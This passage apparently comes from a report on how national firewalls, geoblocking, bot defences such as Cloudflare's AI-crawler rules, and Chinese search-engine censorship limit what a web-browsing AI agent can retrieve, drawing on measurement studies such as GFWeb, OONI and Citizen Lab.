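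*GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to the firewall's HTTP and HTTPS filters. These are harder to test because a TCP connection normally takes several packets to open, and the firewall keeps interfering for about 90 seconds after a block. The researchers found that the firewall treats a connection as open after the client's first packet, so they could send that packet, immediately send another naming the site, and wait for a forged reset. They avoided the 90 seconds of interference by changing the port number each time. Their machines in China did not reply, so any resets had to come from filtering equipment.

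From February 2022 to September 2023, GFWeb tested 1.02 billion names and found 943,000 registered domains blocked over HTTP and 55,000 over HTTPS. Because most websites now use HTTPS, the HTTP figure overstates how much of the current web an agent would be unable to reach. Only about 7,100 blocking targets appeared on all three of the DNS, HTTP and HTTPS lists for at least three months. By the time of the GFWeb study, China had corrected nine of the ten DNS rules that GFWatch had found to block the most unrelated sites.

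Wu and colleagues tested up to 227 million domains at a time between November 2023 and March 2025, with a break from March to October 2024. The Henan firewall blocked 4.2 million of them at some point, more than five times as many as the national firewall. Much of the difference comes from a few very broad rules, including one that blocked every domain ending in .com.au, which most Australian businesses use.

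These totals do not establish a trend, because GFWatch counted individual names, including subdomains, while GFWeb's main figures count registered domains, and each study tested different names against different filters. The QUIC study discussed in the previous section found about 102,000 names on China's HTTPS blocklist, nearly twice GFWeb's figure, but its test list included subdomains.

### Why two users in one country get different results

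Provinces such as Henan may also add their own blocks. Wu and colleagues found that the Henan firewall blocked an average of 122 of the 10,000 popular domains, even on connections to other parts of China. They found no regional filter in the six other places they tested, but they could test only from data centers there. For now, someone in Zhengzhou, Henan's capital, can expect some sites that load in Shanghai to be blocked.

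The route a request takes also matters. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pathfinder*, studied this over 60 weeks in 120 countries where they had detected censorship. They rented access to more than 144,000 vantage points, using home connections because filters tend to be stricter there than in data centers. (ICLab, an earlier project that Zhang and Sastry describe, covered more than 60 countries but relied on VPNs.)

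From each vantage point, the researchers sent plain HTTP requests to several of their own servers around the world. Every request named a site known to be blocked in that country, but the servers all returned the same fixed page, so any other reply suggested interference. Only the destination and the route to it changed. In 110 of the 120 countries, some routes had more blocking than others. In India, filters blocked 8 percent of requests on routes to servers in the Middle East, compared with 40 to 60 percent on other routes.

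Liang and colleagues found that some cloud companies connect directly to local providers, so traffic to their servers bypasses the filters further along the usual route. Where a website rents its servers can therefore affect whether an Indian user can open it. The study covered only unencrypted requests, and results for HTTPS may differ.

Results can vary even between the same two machines. *Understanding Routing-Induced Censorship Changes Globally* (Bhaskar and Pearce, 2024) examines how routers share traffic among equally good paths. A router chooses the path using numbers in each packet, including the source port, which a device normally changes for every connection. Bhaskar and Pearce sent sensitive requests into 21 countries, changing only the source port and the last part of the source address.

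The amount of censorship the researchers observed changed in 17 of the 21 countries, affecting 42 percent of the IP addresses tested and 51 percent of the networks. Some combinations of source address and port revealed up to twice as much blocking as others. The researchers counted a difference only if it persisted through repeated tests 30 minutes apart, so random packet loss is an unlikely explanation. In some cases a filter on one path had probably failed, and in others the paths crossed regions with different filters.

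This makes a successful retry hard to interpret. If an agent fails to open the exiles' site and succeeds a minute later, the first failure may have been a brief fault, or it may have been censorship that the second connection avoided by taking a path with no working filter.

### Sources of error

Raw anomaly counts can be a badly misleading measure of censorship. Riedler and colleagues started with about 20 million OONI anomalies from September 2024 to February 2025. France and Brazil had two of the three highest counts, while Kazakhstan, which the American organization Freedom House rates as "not free", ranked 25th. One likely reason is that countries with more volunteers have more tests, and so more anomalies.

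For blocking that didn't involve DNS, Riedler and colleagues then counted a domain only if a remote test on the same network also found interference. They rechecked DNS anomalies separately where they could. Iran, Russia and China moved to the top of the list, and France fell to 13th, though some false positives remained.

Outages can be mistaken for censorship, and testing a single site can't rule them out. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarizes a case from *Advancing the Art of Censorship Data Analysis* (Raman and colleagues, 2023). On the first day of an internet shutdown, the failures looked like the blocking of particular websites. But tests that should have succeeded regardless of content also failed about ten times as often as before, because the whole network was disrupted.

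Websites that vary by country can be mistaken for blocked ones. A content delivery network may direct a volunteer in Nairobi to a nearby server and the control request to one in Europe, which can look like DNS tampering. If the site also serves Kenyan visitors a local edition, the page's title, headers and length may all differ from the control's. OONI considers its HTTP-diff results particularly prone to false positives for this reason.

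Bot defenses can have the same effect, since a website may reject an automated test and let the control request through. Riedler and colleagues list the website's own firewall as a possible cause of an anomaly. They also checked an apparent block of chatgpt.com on Deutsche Telekom's network by hand and found it was a false positive.

Other errors come from the choice of sites. OONI and Censored Planet both rely on test lists from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Censored Planet tests about 2,000 domains a week from these lists and a ranking of popular sites. OONI has results for more than 27,000, partly because volunteers can add sites. That's still a tiny part of the web. GFWeb found 943,000 domains blocked over HTTP in China over 20 months, while OONI's volunteers there found 275 in the same period.

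Popularity is a poor guide to what censors block. More than 98 percent of the blocking targets GFWeb found were outside the 100,000 most popular domains. *Automatic Generation of Web Censorship Probe Lists* (2024) presents a way to find domains to test without relying on people to suggest them. The system found 1,490 potentially blocked domains by crawling just 71,960 web addresses. Follow-up tests against the Great Firewall confirmed that 527 of the domains identified from Beijing and Shanghai were blocked. Many of the other potentially blocked domains were not confirmed.

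Volunteers are also unevenly spread. Testing tends to surge when people notice a block, which leaves few earlier results for comparison. By July 2023, censors in China had made the shortage worse by blocking OONI's website and the servers that collect its data.

Some contributors may also send bad data, either because their installation is faulty or because they want to discredit the project. OONI's *Year in Review* describes a defense based on anonymous credentials, which would let contributors prove that their device has a long record of testing without revealing who they are. OONI was still building this into its software when it published the review.

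### What an anomaly rate of 4 to 8 percent can mean

These errors matter most when the anomaly rate is low. For example, Voidly's *AI Services Censorship Report* (2026) used two weeks of OONI results from April 2026 for five domains belonging to ChatGPT, OpenAI, Claude and Gemini. In Russia, between 3.8 and 8.1 percent of the results were anomalies. Voidly, which also makes a VPN, concluded that Russia interferes with all five domains, and suggested that the rates were so similar because internet providers were doing the filtering.

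Yet the report applies the "interference" label to any anomaly rate above zero and below 50 percent, so all five domains also receive it in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Germany and Spain. Hardly anyone would accept the label as good evidence of censorship in Canada, so it shouldn't count as good evidence of censorship in Russia either.

A national anomaly rate alone can't show whether a site is censored, because unreliable connections and a total block by one provider can produce the same rate. Suppose volunteers in one country run 1,000 tests of a site and 60 show anomalies, a rate of 6 percent. Weak mobile connections might have caused a few failures on every network, without any censorship. Or one provider might account for exactly those 60 tests and block the site for all its customers, while every other provider lets it through.

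To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to break the 60 anomalies down by network and type of error, check whether they recur, and compare them with the failure rate for harmless sites on the same networks. If harmless sites also fail 6 percent of the time, there's no reason to suspect a block on this site in particular. To support its claim about Russia, Voidly would need to show how results differ between providers and which method of blocking was used. It acknowledges that a national figure can hide those differences and that its data for these services doesn't identify the method.

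Voidly's sample sizes are also hard to interpret. It reports a 28 percent anomaly rate for chatgpt.com in Pakistan from a sample of five. Five individual tests can't produce that rate, because one anomaly would be 20 percent and two would be 40. The sample presumably consists of five batches of tests, and the reader can't tell how many tests each batch contained.

A rate this low is not enough to determine whether Russia interferes with these services. Voidly's result for ChatGPT in China is much more convincing. Every test failed, and although the sample was small (12 to 14), the result agrees with the separate DNS study, in which 97 to 98 percent of answers were wrong.

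### What an agent's designer can use

The most practical products of this research are lists of domains that censors are known to block. OONI lets software look up its results, and GFWatch was set up to publish new data daily. An agent that can't open the exiles' site from the user's network can check whether OONI's volunteers on that network have had the same error. If they have had it for weeks while the control requests succeeded, the agent has good reason to suspect a block and look for the report elsewhere.

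OONI and Censored Planet maintain patterns for recognizing known block pages, and a fetching tool could check each page against these patterns before passing its text to the model. This will catch fewer blocks over time because HTTPS has made block pages less common.

A tool could also check DNS answers against the addresses that censors use. GFWatch recorded 1,781 IPv4 and 1,799 IPv6 addresses in China's forged answers. Some belong to real companies, including Facebook and Dropbox, so the tool can't reject every answer that contains a listed address. It would have to check whether the site is likely to be hosted at that address. A Dropbox address would be suspicious in an answer for the exiles' site but could be correct for Dropbox itself.

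All of these lists go out of date. More than half the domains on China's DNS and HTTP blocklists stayed there for at least three months, but HTTPS blocks tended to be shorter. OONI reports that blocks during elections and protests typically last from a few hours to several weeks, so a monthly update could miss one.

To protect users in censored countries, Riedler and colleagues also withhold the blocked domains they found unless an official list already includes them. Most of the web has never been tested for blocking. If the exiles had set up their site the week after the dam collapsed, it might not appear in any of these collections, and an agent shouldn't treat its absence as evidence that the site is accessible.

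## Websites that refuse visitors by country or refuse bots

A page can also fail to load because the website blocks the visitor. An agent that fetches pages from a server in Virginia avoids most filters on its user's network, but websites treat it as an American visitor, and often as a bot.

### How a website refuses a country

To geoblock, a site or its delivery network looks up the visitor's IP address in a database that matches ranges of addresses to places. The lookup can identify a region within a country. In *403 Forbidden*, McDonald, Bernhard and colleagues (2018) requested one site from many addresses in Russia. Only the addresses in Crimea received the geoblocking page of App Engine, Google's hosting service.

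Content delivery networks make geoblocking easy. Cloudflare's customers can write rules that admit visitors, refuse them or make them pass a test first, based on their IP address, country or network, such as a cloud company's. In 2018, only customers on the Enterprise plan could normally refuse a whole country.

A site can refuse a visitor at any stage of a request. Its DNS servers can decline to answer resolvers abroad, its web server can ignore connection attempts, or it can break off the TLS setup. If the connection succeeds, the site usually refuses with a short page and the status code 403 ("forbidden"), or occasionally 451 ("unavailable for legal reasons"). A government's filter can cause most of the same errors.

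### Reasons for geoblocking

American companies that do business with a sanctioned country risk fines, so many refuse visitors from there. At the time of the 2018 study, App Engine blocked visitors from Cuba, Iran, Syria, Sudan, North Korea and Crimea on every site it hosted. Sites also refuse visitors for commercial reasons. A streaming service may hold the rights to a film in only some countries, and a shop may not deliver abroad or may want to charge different prices there.

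Several large American news sites responded to the European Union's data protection regulation by blocking European visitors when it came into force in May 2018. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, cites an estimate that 13.7 percent of American media outlets still geoblock. An agent browsing from Paris might therefore be unable to open an Ohio newspaper that an agent in Virginia could read.

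Some website owners refuse visitors from countries that are the source of a lot of spam or attempts to break into accounts. Russian government sites began refusing foreign visitors in 2022 to withstand attacks that flooded them with traffic. Governments may also want to keep foreigners from reading what they publish. Most of the evidence for this concerns China, but some American government and military sites refuse visitors from mainland China and Hong Kong.

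### The first large study

To measure how common geoblocking was worldwide, McDonald and colleagues rented access to home connections in 177 countries. They started with the 10,000 most popular sites and removed those that were risky to visit or known to be censored, to protect the people whose connections they used. This left 8,003 sites.

The researchers requested each site three times from each country, picked out unusually short pages and grouped similar ones. They then read the groups to find pages that gave the visitor's location as the reason for refusal. Wherever such a page appeared, they requested the site 20 more times and counted it as geoblocked only if at least 80 percent of all attempts returned the same refusal.

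One hundred sites blocked visitors from at least one country. The median country was blocked by only three sites, but Syria was blocked by 71, Iran by 67, and Sudan and Cuba by 66 each. China and Nigeria came next, with 11 each. In a separate sample of sites that use content delivery networks, drawn from the million most popular sites, 4.4 percent blocked at least one country.

Cloudflare also gave the researchers a snapshot of its customers' rules from July 2018. About 37 percent of Enterprise sites blocked at least one country, and 16.5 percent blocked North Korea. Very few North Koreans can use the internet, so sanctions are a much more likely reason than spam. Because of a software fault, customers on cheaper plans could also block countries for about four months that year. Customers on the free plan most often blocked China and Russia, which suggests they were more worried about abuse.

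The study counted only refusals that named location as the cause, so it missed sites that let the connection time out. Bot defenses can also easily be mistaken for geoblocking. In an early test, 286 of 1,068 apparent refusals disappeared when the researchers opened the sites in an ordinary browser. All 286 came from Akamai, a content delivery network that used the same page for refused countries and suspected bots, so an agent that receives this page can't tell which reason applies.

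Geoblocking can also distort measurements of censorship. The researchers found geoblocking pages in OONI's data for 97 domains, or 9 percent of its global test list.

### Sanctions and Cuba

Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Discrimination of Users in Sanctioned States*, studied one country, Cuba, in more depth. In May 2023, they tested 10,093 domains from a home connection there. Most came from a ranking of popular domains, and the rest from Cuban users and a list that Cubans maintain. Many of the domains were not working websites, and only 6,396 passed the control tests from the United States and Britain.

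The researchers traced the route of failed connections to distinguish geoblocking from Cuban censorship. They attributed a failure to a Cuban filter if packets disappeared at the exchange that carries all of Cuba's international traffic, and to the website if packets got as far as its network. They found 14 censored domains and 546 geoblocked ones. McDonald and colleagues had found 66 sites refusing Cuba in 2018, but they looked only for explicit refusal pages, so the difference doesn't show how much geoblocking grew.

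Of the 546 domains, 395 returned some kind of page, usually with a 403 code. The other 151 produced only lookup or connection errors. Altogether, 88 percent gave visitors no useful explanation. The dating site match.com, for example, mentions the embargo in its terms of service, but Cubans can't read them because the connection times out.

Thirty-two domains sent a refusal with the status code 200, which means success. The shopping site Etsy returned its normal header and links, but with its sanctions policy in place of the goods. A fetching tool that checks only the status code would miss the refusal.

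These sites could display a clear notice with very little effort. Amazon's content delivery network had two refusal pages that differed by only one phrase. Visitors saw either an explanation that the site's owner had blocked their country or just "Request blocked."

Many of the sites seem to refuse Cubans without legal need. The United States has permitted some free online services for Cuba since 2010 and widened the permission in 2015. *How Geoblocking Limits Digital Access in Sanctioned States* (Oppenheimer, Ablove and Ensafi, 2024) nevertheless lists bioRxiv, a free archive of biology papers, among the blocked sites. Cubans also couldn't open an article by the polling company Gallup on American attitudes to relations with Cuba.

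Oppenheimer and colleagues think companies block all of Cuba because they have little experience with sanctions and worry that the American government could withdraw the exemptions. Blocking makes some sense for a company, since it earns almost nothing from Cuban visitors and could be fined for a mistake. But Ablove and colleagues found no case in which the American authorities had punished a company for offering a free online service in Cuba.

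The study used one connection, and its list favored internationally popular sites, but it still gives a good idea of which pages an agent running on a laptop in Cuba could not open. The same agent could open most of these pages from a server in Virginia.

### Chinese government websites

An agent outside China faces the reverse problem. In November 2025, Brussee tested all 13,508 sites in China's official database of government websites through home connections in 14 places: Shanghai, Hong Kong, Taiwan and 11 foreign countries. Each site had three chances to respond within 15 seconds, each through a different connection.

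From Shanghai, 91.3 percent of the sites loaded, compared with 66.4 percent from Hong Kong and 64.9 percent from Taiwan. From every other location tested, fewer than half loaded, ranging from 46.7 percent in the Netherlands to 49.7 percent in South Africa.

| Result outside mainland China | Share of sites | Brussee's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No address found | 2–3% | The site's DNS servers answer only resolvers in China |
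| 403 "forbidden" | 5–7% | The site refuses foreign addresses |
| Error from a delivery network | Under 1% | The network sends foreigners to machines that don't serve the site |
| Timeout | 38–40% | Mostly bottlenecks in the network inside China |

Only the first three are geoblocking. 1,125 sites (8.3 percent) refused requests from the United States, either by DNS or with a 403 code. Brussee estimates that the true figure could be as high as 10.5 percent, because some sites that timed out would have refused the request if it had reached them.

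Brussee offers two kinds of evidence that most timeouts were not deliberate. First, a request traced from the Netherlands to a provincial department in Shaanxi entered China quickly, moved between Huizhou, Beijing and Taiyuan, slowed down, and disappeared after reaching Xi'an. Second, timeouts were rare around Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou, where the main international gateways are, and tended to be more common further inland. Xinjiang and Tibet did not have especially many timeouts, although a policy of hiding information would probably have concentrated on politically sensitive regions like these.

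The geographic pattern is better evidence than a single trace, but it isn't conclusive. Websites can refuse visitors by not responding to their connection attempts, as 95 domains did in the Cuba study, and from abroad this looks just like a bottleneck. Where Brussee found timeouts, they usually affected nearly every government site in the prefecture, which could be due to poor connections or a shared firewall.

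Government priorities may also contribute indirectly. Inspectors in China fail a government website if too many of its pages take more than 15 seconds to load, but the rules don't require tests from abroad, so local officials have little reason to pay for better international connections. The Great Firewall might also slow requests by inspecting traffic, although nobody has established this.

The explicit refusals appear to be mostly local decisions. Anhui province has consistently refused foreign visitors to its websites since October 2022, and many of its cities and departments do the same. The Supreme People's Court has refused them on its Chinese-language site since September 2023. Jiangxi province blocked its provincial sites in early 2025 but had stopped by the time of the tests.

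Brussee found no public document that orders geoblocking, but China's cabinet warned in 2022 that people could uncover state secrets by combining pieces of published information. A leak makes a website automatically fail its inspection, which can harm an official's career. Brussee considers these concerns a plausible motive for geoblocking but calls the evidence circumstantial.

These failures affect ordinary research as well as politically sensitive questions. Suppose a company in Germany asks an agent about new factory emission rules in Anhui. If the agent's server is in Europe or the United States, it may not be able to open the provincial government's site. It might then rely on a law firm's summary or an old news report, or wrongly conclude that the province hasn't published the rules. If the search company's crawler also runs outside China, the official page may be missing from the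 search results.

An agent's next step depends on whether it met a refusal or a bottleneck. A timeout may be worth another attempt, preferably from Hong Kong, where about two-thirds of the sites loaded. After a consistent 403, the agent needs a vantage point in mainland China or a copy of the page elsewhere. The vantage point may be hard to arrange because most VPN companies have no servers in mainland China. The agent should not assume in either case that the government is hiding the particular document it wants.

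### Refusals aimed at bots

A website can also refuse agents because they are automated. The mildest method is robots.txt, a public file that lists which crawlers may visit which parts of a site. Crawlers can ignore the file, but if a search company's crawler obeys it, off-limits pages may never enter the company's index and may be missing from an agent's search results without notice.

Sites can block the IP addresses of data centers, since few people browse from them. Brussee used home connections partly to avoid being mistaken for spam from a data center. The servers and cloud browsers that AI companies use to fetch pages usually run in data centers, so a site can block them even in countries where it accepts human visitors.

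Challenge pages are another common defense. They require the visitor to solve a puzzle, or the browser to run a small program that checks whether it behaves like a normal browser. A simple tool that only downloads text can't do either, so it receives the challenge instead of the article. Some site owners challenge only visitors from certain countries. People there can get through with a little effort, but many agents can't.

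### Cloudflare's rules for AI bots

Cloudflare's choices matter because so many sites use its network. Cloudflare (2026) divides AI bots into three categories. "Search" bots collect pages for an index, "Training" bots collect material for building models, and "Agent" bots act for a person in real time. The last category includes agents that operate a browser and tools that fetch pages for chatbots. Site owners can allow each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages with ads.

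From September 15, 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new domains allow Search bots but block Training and Agent bots on pages with advertisements (Cloudflare, *Block AI Bots*). Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare’s AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot*, reported that free accounts would also move to these defaults unless their owners changed the settings.

Under these defaults, an agent may find an article but be unable to read it. A search crawler can index a news story that carries advertisements, so the agent sees the headline and a short extract, but Cloudflare blocks it from opening the story. In the dam example, the agent might see "140 dead" in the search results but be unable to check where the exiles got the figure. Cloudflare may find it harder to recognize an agent that works through the user's own browser, although the definition covers that agent too.

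Google's main crawler collects pages for both search and AI training, so under the rules announced in July, a site that blocked training would have blocked the crawler entirely and could have lost its place in Google's results. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026), published on the day the defaults took effect, announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft that lets sites disallow training and stay in search results. Crawlers covered by the arrangement receive the label "Accountable".

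Cloudflare has also begun writing robots.txt files for its customers. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that a feature called Bot Preference Sync, available on every plan, generates the file from the owner's settings. *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point* (Manic, 2026) points out that the three settings can't express a separate policy for each crawler. An owner who wants to admit one company's agent and refuse another's needs other controls.

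Publishers refuse bots mainly for financial reasons. Sites funded by advertising need human visitors, and Cloudflare explained in 2025 that these sites accepted search crawlers for decades because search engines sent them readers. AI companies use the sites' material to answer questions in their own apps and typically send far fewer readers. Roger Lynch, head of the magazine publisher Condé Nast, welcomed Cloudflare's move that year to require permission for AI crawling as a step toward "a fair value exchange".

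This reasoning is strongest for training, where a company copies a whole site for its own use. An agent opens a page because a particular person wants to know what it says, which is closer to an ordinary visit. But that person will probably never see the advertisements, so the publisher still earns nothing. According to The Decoder, the reason for the default is that advertisements signal that a site wants human visitors.

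### Which news sources remain open to crawlers

A news outlet paid by a government to spread its message doesn't depend on advertising the way independent outlets do, and it has good reason to allow every crawler. If independent outlets refuse crawlers and state-controlled ones don't, a larger share of the news available to AI systems will come from state-controlled outlets, even without censorship.

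*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this in web data that AI companies use for training. The researchers searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from known state media outlets. Both are large text collections based on the public web archive Common Crawl. The resulting dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles in 114 languages. The researchers also used it to test how retrieved state media affects models' answers.

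"State media" here includes independent public broadcasters such as the BBC as well as outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The State Media Monitor database assigns each outlet to one of seven levels according to its funding, ownership and editorial control. Li and colleagues combined the three most controlled levels into one group and the other four into another.

In the English data, state-controlled outlets supplied 39 percent of state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. Their share jumped twice. In 2016, the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent outlets held steady. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of their earlier number, while those from controlled outlets changed much less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to independent outlets opting out of crawlers. This explanation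 fits the page counts well, although changes in how Common Crawl collects pages could also have contributed.

The researchers applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so an outlet that lost its independence recently counts as controlled from the start. This affects the United States, which has the most English pages in the dataset, because State Media Monitor moved the agency that runs Voice of America from the independent group to the controlled one in 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent, so the trend doesn't depend on that reclassification.

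The 93 percent figure is a share of state media pages, not of all news or the whole web. The dataset includes privately owned outlets only if a government controls them, and state media of every kind made up only 0.36 percent of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets went from about 14 in every 10,000 pages to about 18, while independent public broadcasters fell from about 22 to just over 1. The controlled share therefore rose mostly because pages from independent broadcasters largely disappeared.

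State media matters more in languages with little written material online. It supplied 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages and 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages in the multilingual data, and more than half of each share came from controlled outlets.

Search results may have changed less than this training data. Google and Microsoft build their indexes with their own crawlers, and a publisher that refuses Common Crawl may still allow these crawlers because they bring readers. An agent that searches a live commercial index could find BBC articles missing from FineWeb. An agent that relies on a stored collection of pages is more likely to miss such articles, particularly if the collection was built from a public archive.

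## Removal of material from platforms and search results

An agent that can reach every website it tries may still miss the article it needs, because someone has deleted the article or kept it out of the search results.

### What an agent sees when material is removed

Deleting material at the source is the most thorough way to remove it. Suppose people living near the collapsed dam post lists of the missing on a domestic social network, and the platform deletes them. An agent that has the address of a deleted post gets a "not found" error or a notice, but without the address it has no sign that the post existed. Connecting through a server abroad doesn't help, and the agent can retrieve the post only if somebody copied it before it was deleted.

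In China, the authorities can fine a company or revoke its license for failing to control what its users post, so companies do most of the deleting themselves. *Missing Links* (Knockel, Kato and Dirks, 2023) cites an official count of 166 million public complaints about prohibited material online in 2021, of which about 53 million concerned Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. In official figures for 2020, pornography made up 62 percent of complaints and politics 8 percent. The number of deletions may be very different from the number of complaints.

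A search engine can also remove a page from its results while the page stays online. The next result moves up, and the agent receives a list that looks ordinary.

Some platforms block certain queries entirely. Weibo displays a notice when it does this, while the video site Bilibili returns a special error code that users never see but software could read. Without a notice or code, a blocked query looks like a search with no matches.

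A search engine can restrict a sensitive query to an approved list of sites, typically government sites and state-controlled media. For example, an agent asking how many people died in a dam failure would get a full page of articles, all reporting nine deaths. This is more likely to mislead the agent than getting no results, because an agent that finds nothing will usually reword its query, while ten articles that agree look like good evidence.

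Finally, a search engine can suppress query suggestions, the phrases it offers while someone types. This matters less to agents because they normally write their own queries. An agent operating a search page in a browser might notice that suggestions are missing, but it can still submit the query.

Search engines can censor HTTPS sites more precisely than a national firewall, because they can show a site for harmless queries and hide it for political ones.

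### How Citizen Lab distinguished censored results from empty ones

Knockel, Kato and Dirks, who work with Citizen Lab, studied eight platforms available in China. They needed to test long passages of text, which often have no matches even without censorship, so they built queries they called truisms, which should always return something.

On Bing, the test was a search for "microsoft" or the test text. Many pages contain the word "microsoft", so if the search returned nothing, the test text must have triggered a rule. On Baidu Zhidao, a question-and-answer site, the test was a search for posts that contained "the" but not the test text. The site's filter reacted to forbidden words even when the query excluded them.

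To detect whether a search was restricted to approved sources, the researchers limited the truism to microsoft.com, a popular site that is accessible in China but unlikely to be on a list of approved news sources. An uncensored search returned pages from the site, while a restricted one returned nothing.

A program then found the words responsible by repeatedly cutting away part of the text and checking whether the rest still triggered the rule. Some rules apply only when several keywords appear together, such as "divorce" and part of Xi Jinping's name. Because platforms sometimes returned nothing for harmless queries, the program repeated the process twice, waiting an hour each time.

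Researchers can misexplain censorship if they don't find the exact term that triggers it. In 2022, after Xi argued in public with Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, a journalist noticed that Weibo was censoring "potato". The rule was aimed at the first three letters, "pot", as slang for marijuana, rather than at Trudeau, whose Chinese nickname means "little potato".

### The three experiments

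Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* covers the search engines Baidu, Sogou and Bing, the social platforms Weibo, Douyin, Bilibili and Baidu Zhidao, and the online shop Jingdong. The researchers tested Bing through a VPN in China and the others from Toronto. They found that only Bing limited its censorship rules to users in mainland China, so an agent that searches Baidu from a server in Virginia also gets censored results.

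The first experiment, in October 2022, tested the names of 18,863 people with popular Wikipedia articles. Of these names, 1,054 were censored on at least one platform. Weibo restricted 474 names, Sogou 282, Baidu 219 and Bing 189. The search engines nearly always used approved lists instead of refusing the query. Baidu and Sogou each refused only two names, those of Xi's daughter and a martial artist critical of China, and Bing refused none. Knockel and colleagues suggest that operators prefer approved lists because users who get no results may switch to a competitor.

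Most of the censored names were political, but some were censored by accident. Weibo restricted searches for the violinist Henryk Wieniawski because his name in Chinese contains the characters for "Winnie", as in Winnie-the-Pooh, a nickname often used to mock Xi Jinping.

In the second experiment, run in February 2023, the researchers joined 505,903 keywords from censorship lists found in other Chinese products into one long text and tested it in pieces. They found 60,774 different rules across seven platforms. Douyin blocked their tests before they could finish. Besides politics and religion, the rules covered pornography, drugs, weapons, gambling and fraud. Because the keywords came from existing lists, this experiment was much better at finding familiar kinds of censorship than new ones.

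The third experiment tested news stories as they appeared. From January 1, 2023, a program checked 16 news feeds in Mandarin, Cantonese, Tibetan and Uyghur every minute. By April 2, it had found 4,438 further censorship rules on Sogou, 1,493 on Baidu and 115 on Bing. Some were probably old rules that the earlier tests had missed, but others had to be new. For example, about two weeks after the International Criminal Court issued its warrant for Vladimir Putin on March 17, Baidu was refusing queries that combined "arrest warrant", "Putin" and "Xi Jinping".

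An agent is therefore especially likely to encounter new restrictions in the days after an event like the dam collapse. The published rules are more than three years old, so an agent can't use them to determine what these platforms censor today.

### Approved lists

The researchers collected the 326 sites that appeared in the results for 83 names that all three search engines restricted. They then tested every site with every name on each search engine to find out which sites it allowed.

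| Search engine and list | Approved sites | News sites | Party or government sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu, shorter list | 70 | 45 | 24 |
| Baidu, longer list | 301 | 221 | 76 |
| Bing, only list | 92 | 82 | 8 |
| Sogou, shortest list | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Sogou, longest list | 67 | 51 | 13 |

The few remaining sites included other search engines and health sites. The state had approved the news sites, and many professed loyalty to the Communist Party. The actual lists could be longer, because the test covered only sites that had appeared for those 83 names.

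Bing used the same list of allowed sites for every name, while Baidu and Sogou chose among several. More sensitive names did not have shorter lists. On average, Baidu allowed the most sites and Sogou the fewest.

An agent abroad may be unable to open even the approved sources. When researchers tried the sites from Toronto, 59 of them (more than one in six) did not load normally.

### Whether Bing censored more than Baidu

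The number of rules is a poor measure of how much a search engine censors. Baidu had 559 rules that restricted results for phrases containing 习, the character for Xi's surname. Bing had only one such rule, but it applied to any query containing that character, so it affected far more searches.

Knockel and colleagues gave each censorship rule an "impact score", the number of pages that Bing's Canadian version returned for the rule's keywords. By this measure, Bing censored more political and religious material than Baidu, while Baidu censored more material about pornography, illegal goods and other crimes. Overall, Sogou censored the most, and Baidu censored slightly more than Bing.

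The political comparison is uncertain because the score for Bing's rule probably includes many pages unrelated to Xi. The character 习 also appears in everyday words such as "study" (学习) and "habit" (习惯). The researchers found that Bing's filter sometimes took neighboring characters into account, so it may have allowed some of those words.

The study gives good reason to doubt that an American company will necessarily offer freer search in China. Bing's approved list was shorter than Baidu's longer one, and Bing restricted nearly as many names as Baidu. But Bing's rules applied only to people in mainland China, so they would not affect an agent searching from elsewhere.

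### Bing's query suggestions in North America

Microsoft sometimes applied its Chinese restrictions outside China. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (Knockel and Ruan, 2022) examined Bing's query suggestions in China, the United States and Canada in December 2021.

The researchers collected 97,698 names in English letters and 7,186 in Chinese characters from Wikipedia articles with at least 1,000 views in a month. They typed each name into Bing without its last letter, in full, and followed by a space. They counted a name as censored if Bing never suggested it but had recorded at least 35 searches for it over six months in the region being tested.

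With Bing set to the United States and English, 32 names in Chinese characters met this test, and 30 of them were politically sensitive in China. Many belonged to Communist Party leaders. The censored names in English letters mostly belonged to people connected with pornography, but also included Xi Jinping, the dissident Liu Xiaobo and Li Wenliang, the doctor who warned colleagues about Covid-19.

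Popular names might include many Chinese politicians anyway, so Knockel and Ruan compared the censored names with random samples of 120 names that Bing did suggest. They used Fisher's exact test, which calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the one they observed would be if both groups had the same share of sensitive names.

| Names tested in the US version | Sensitive among censored names | Sensitive among suggested names | Probability by chance |
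|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 30 of 32 | 11 of 120 | 2.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| All names in English letters | 11 of 641 | 1 of 120 | 0.41 |
| Chinese names in English letters | 8 of 8 | 18 of 120 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The second result is inconclusive because sensitive names are rare in both groups. The third comparison tests another explanation, that Bing was bad at suggesting Chinese names spelled in English letters. If so, it should also have failed to suggest singers and athletes, but all eight missing names were political.

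The researchers chose the threshold of 35 searches after seeing that names above it tended to fall into recognizable categories, including Chinese politics. This could exaggerate the difference, but hardly by enough to explain the result for Chinese characters. The test also can't show whether Microsoft intended the censorship.

Microsoft told Vice that it had fixed a technical error, a "misconfiguration" that had kept some valid suggestions from a small number of users. It said elsewhere that a missing suggestion doesn't necessarily mean Bing has blocked it. An error that applied Chinese settings abroad would fit the statistics, and the list of affected names changed over time, which also points to an accident.

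But the problem continued after Microsoft's reply. On May 18, 2022, the day after Citizen Lab received it, Knockel and Ruan tested all 366 dates of the year. "june fourth", the date of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, was the only one that the US version of Bing never suggested.

They also considered whether searches by people in China had shaped suggestions elsewhere, much as Chinese users' clicks might affect Bing's rankings. This can't fully explain the pattern, because people in China have no reason to avoid searching for Xi Jinping.

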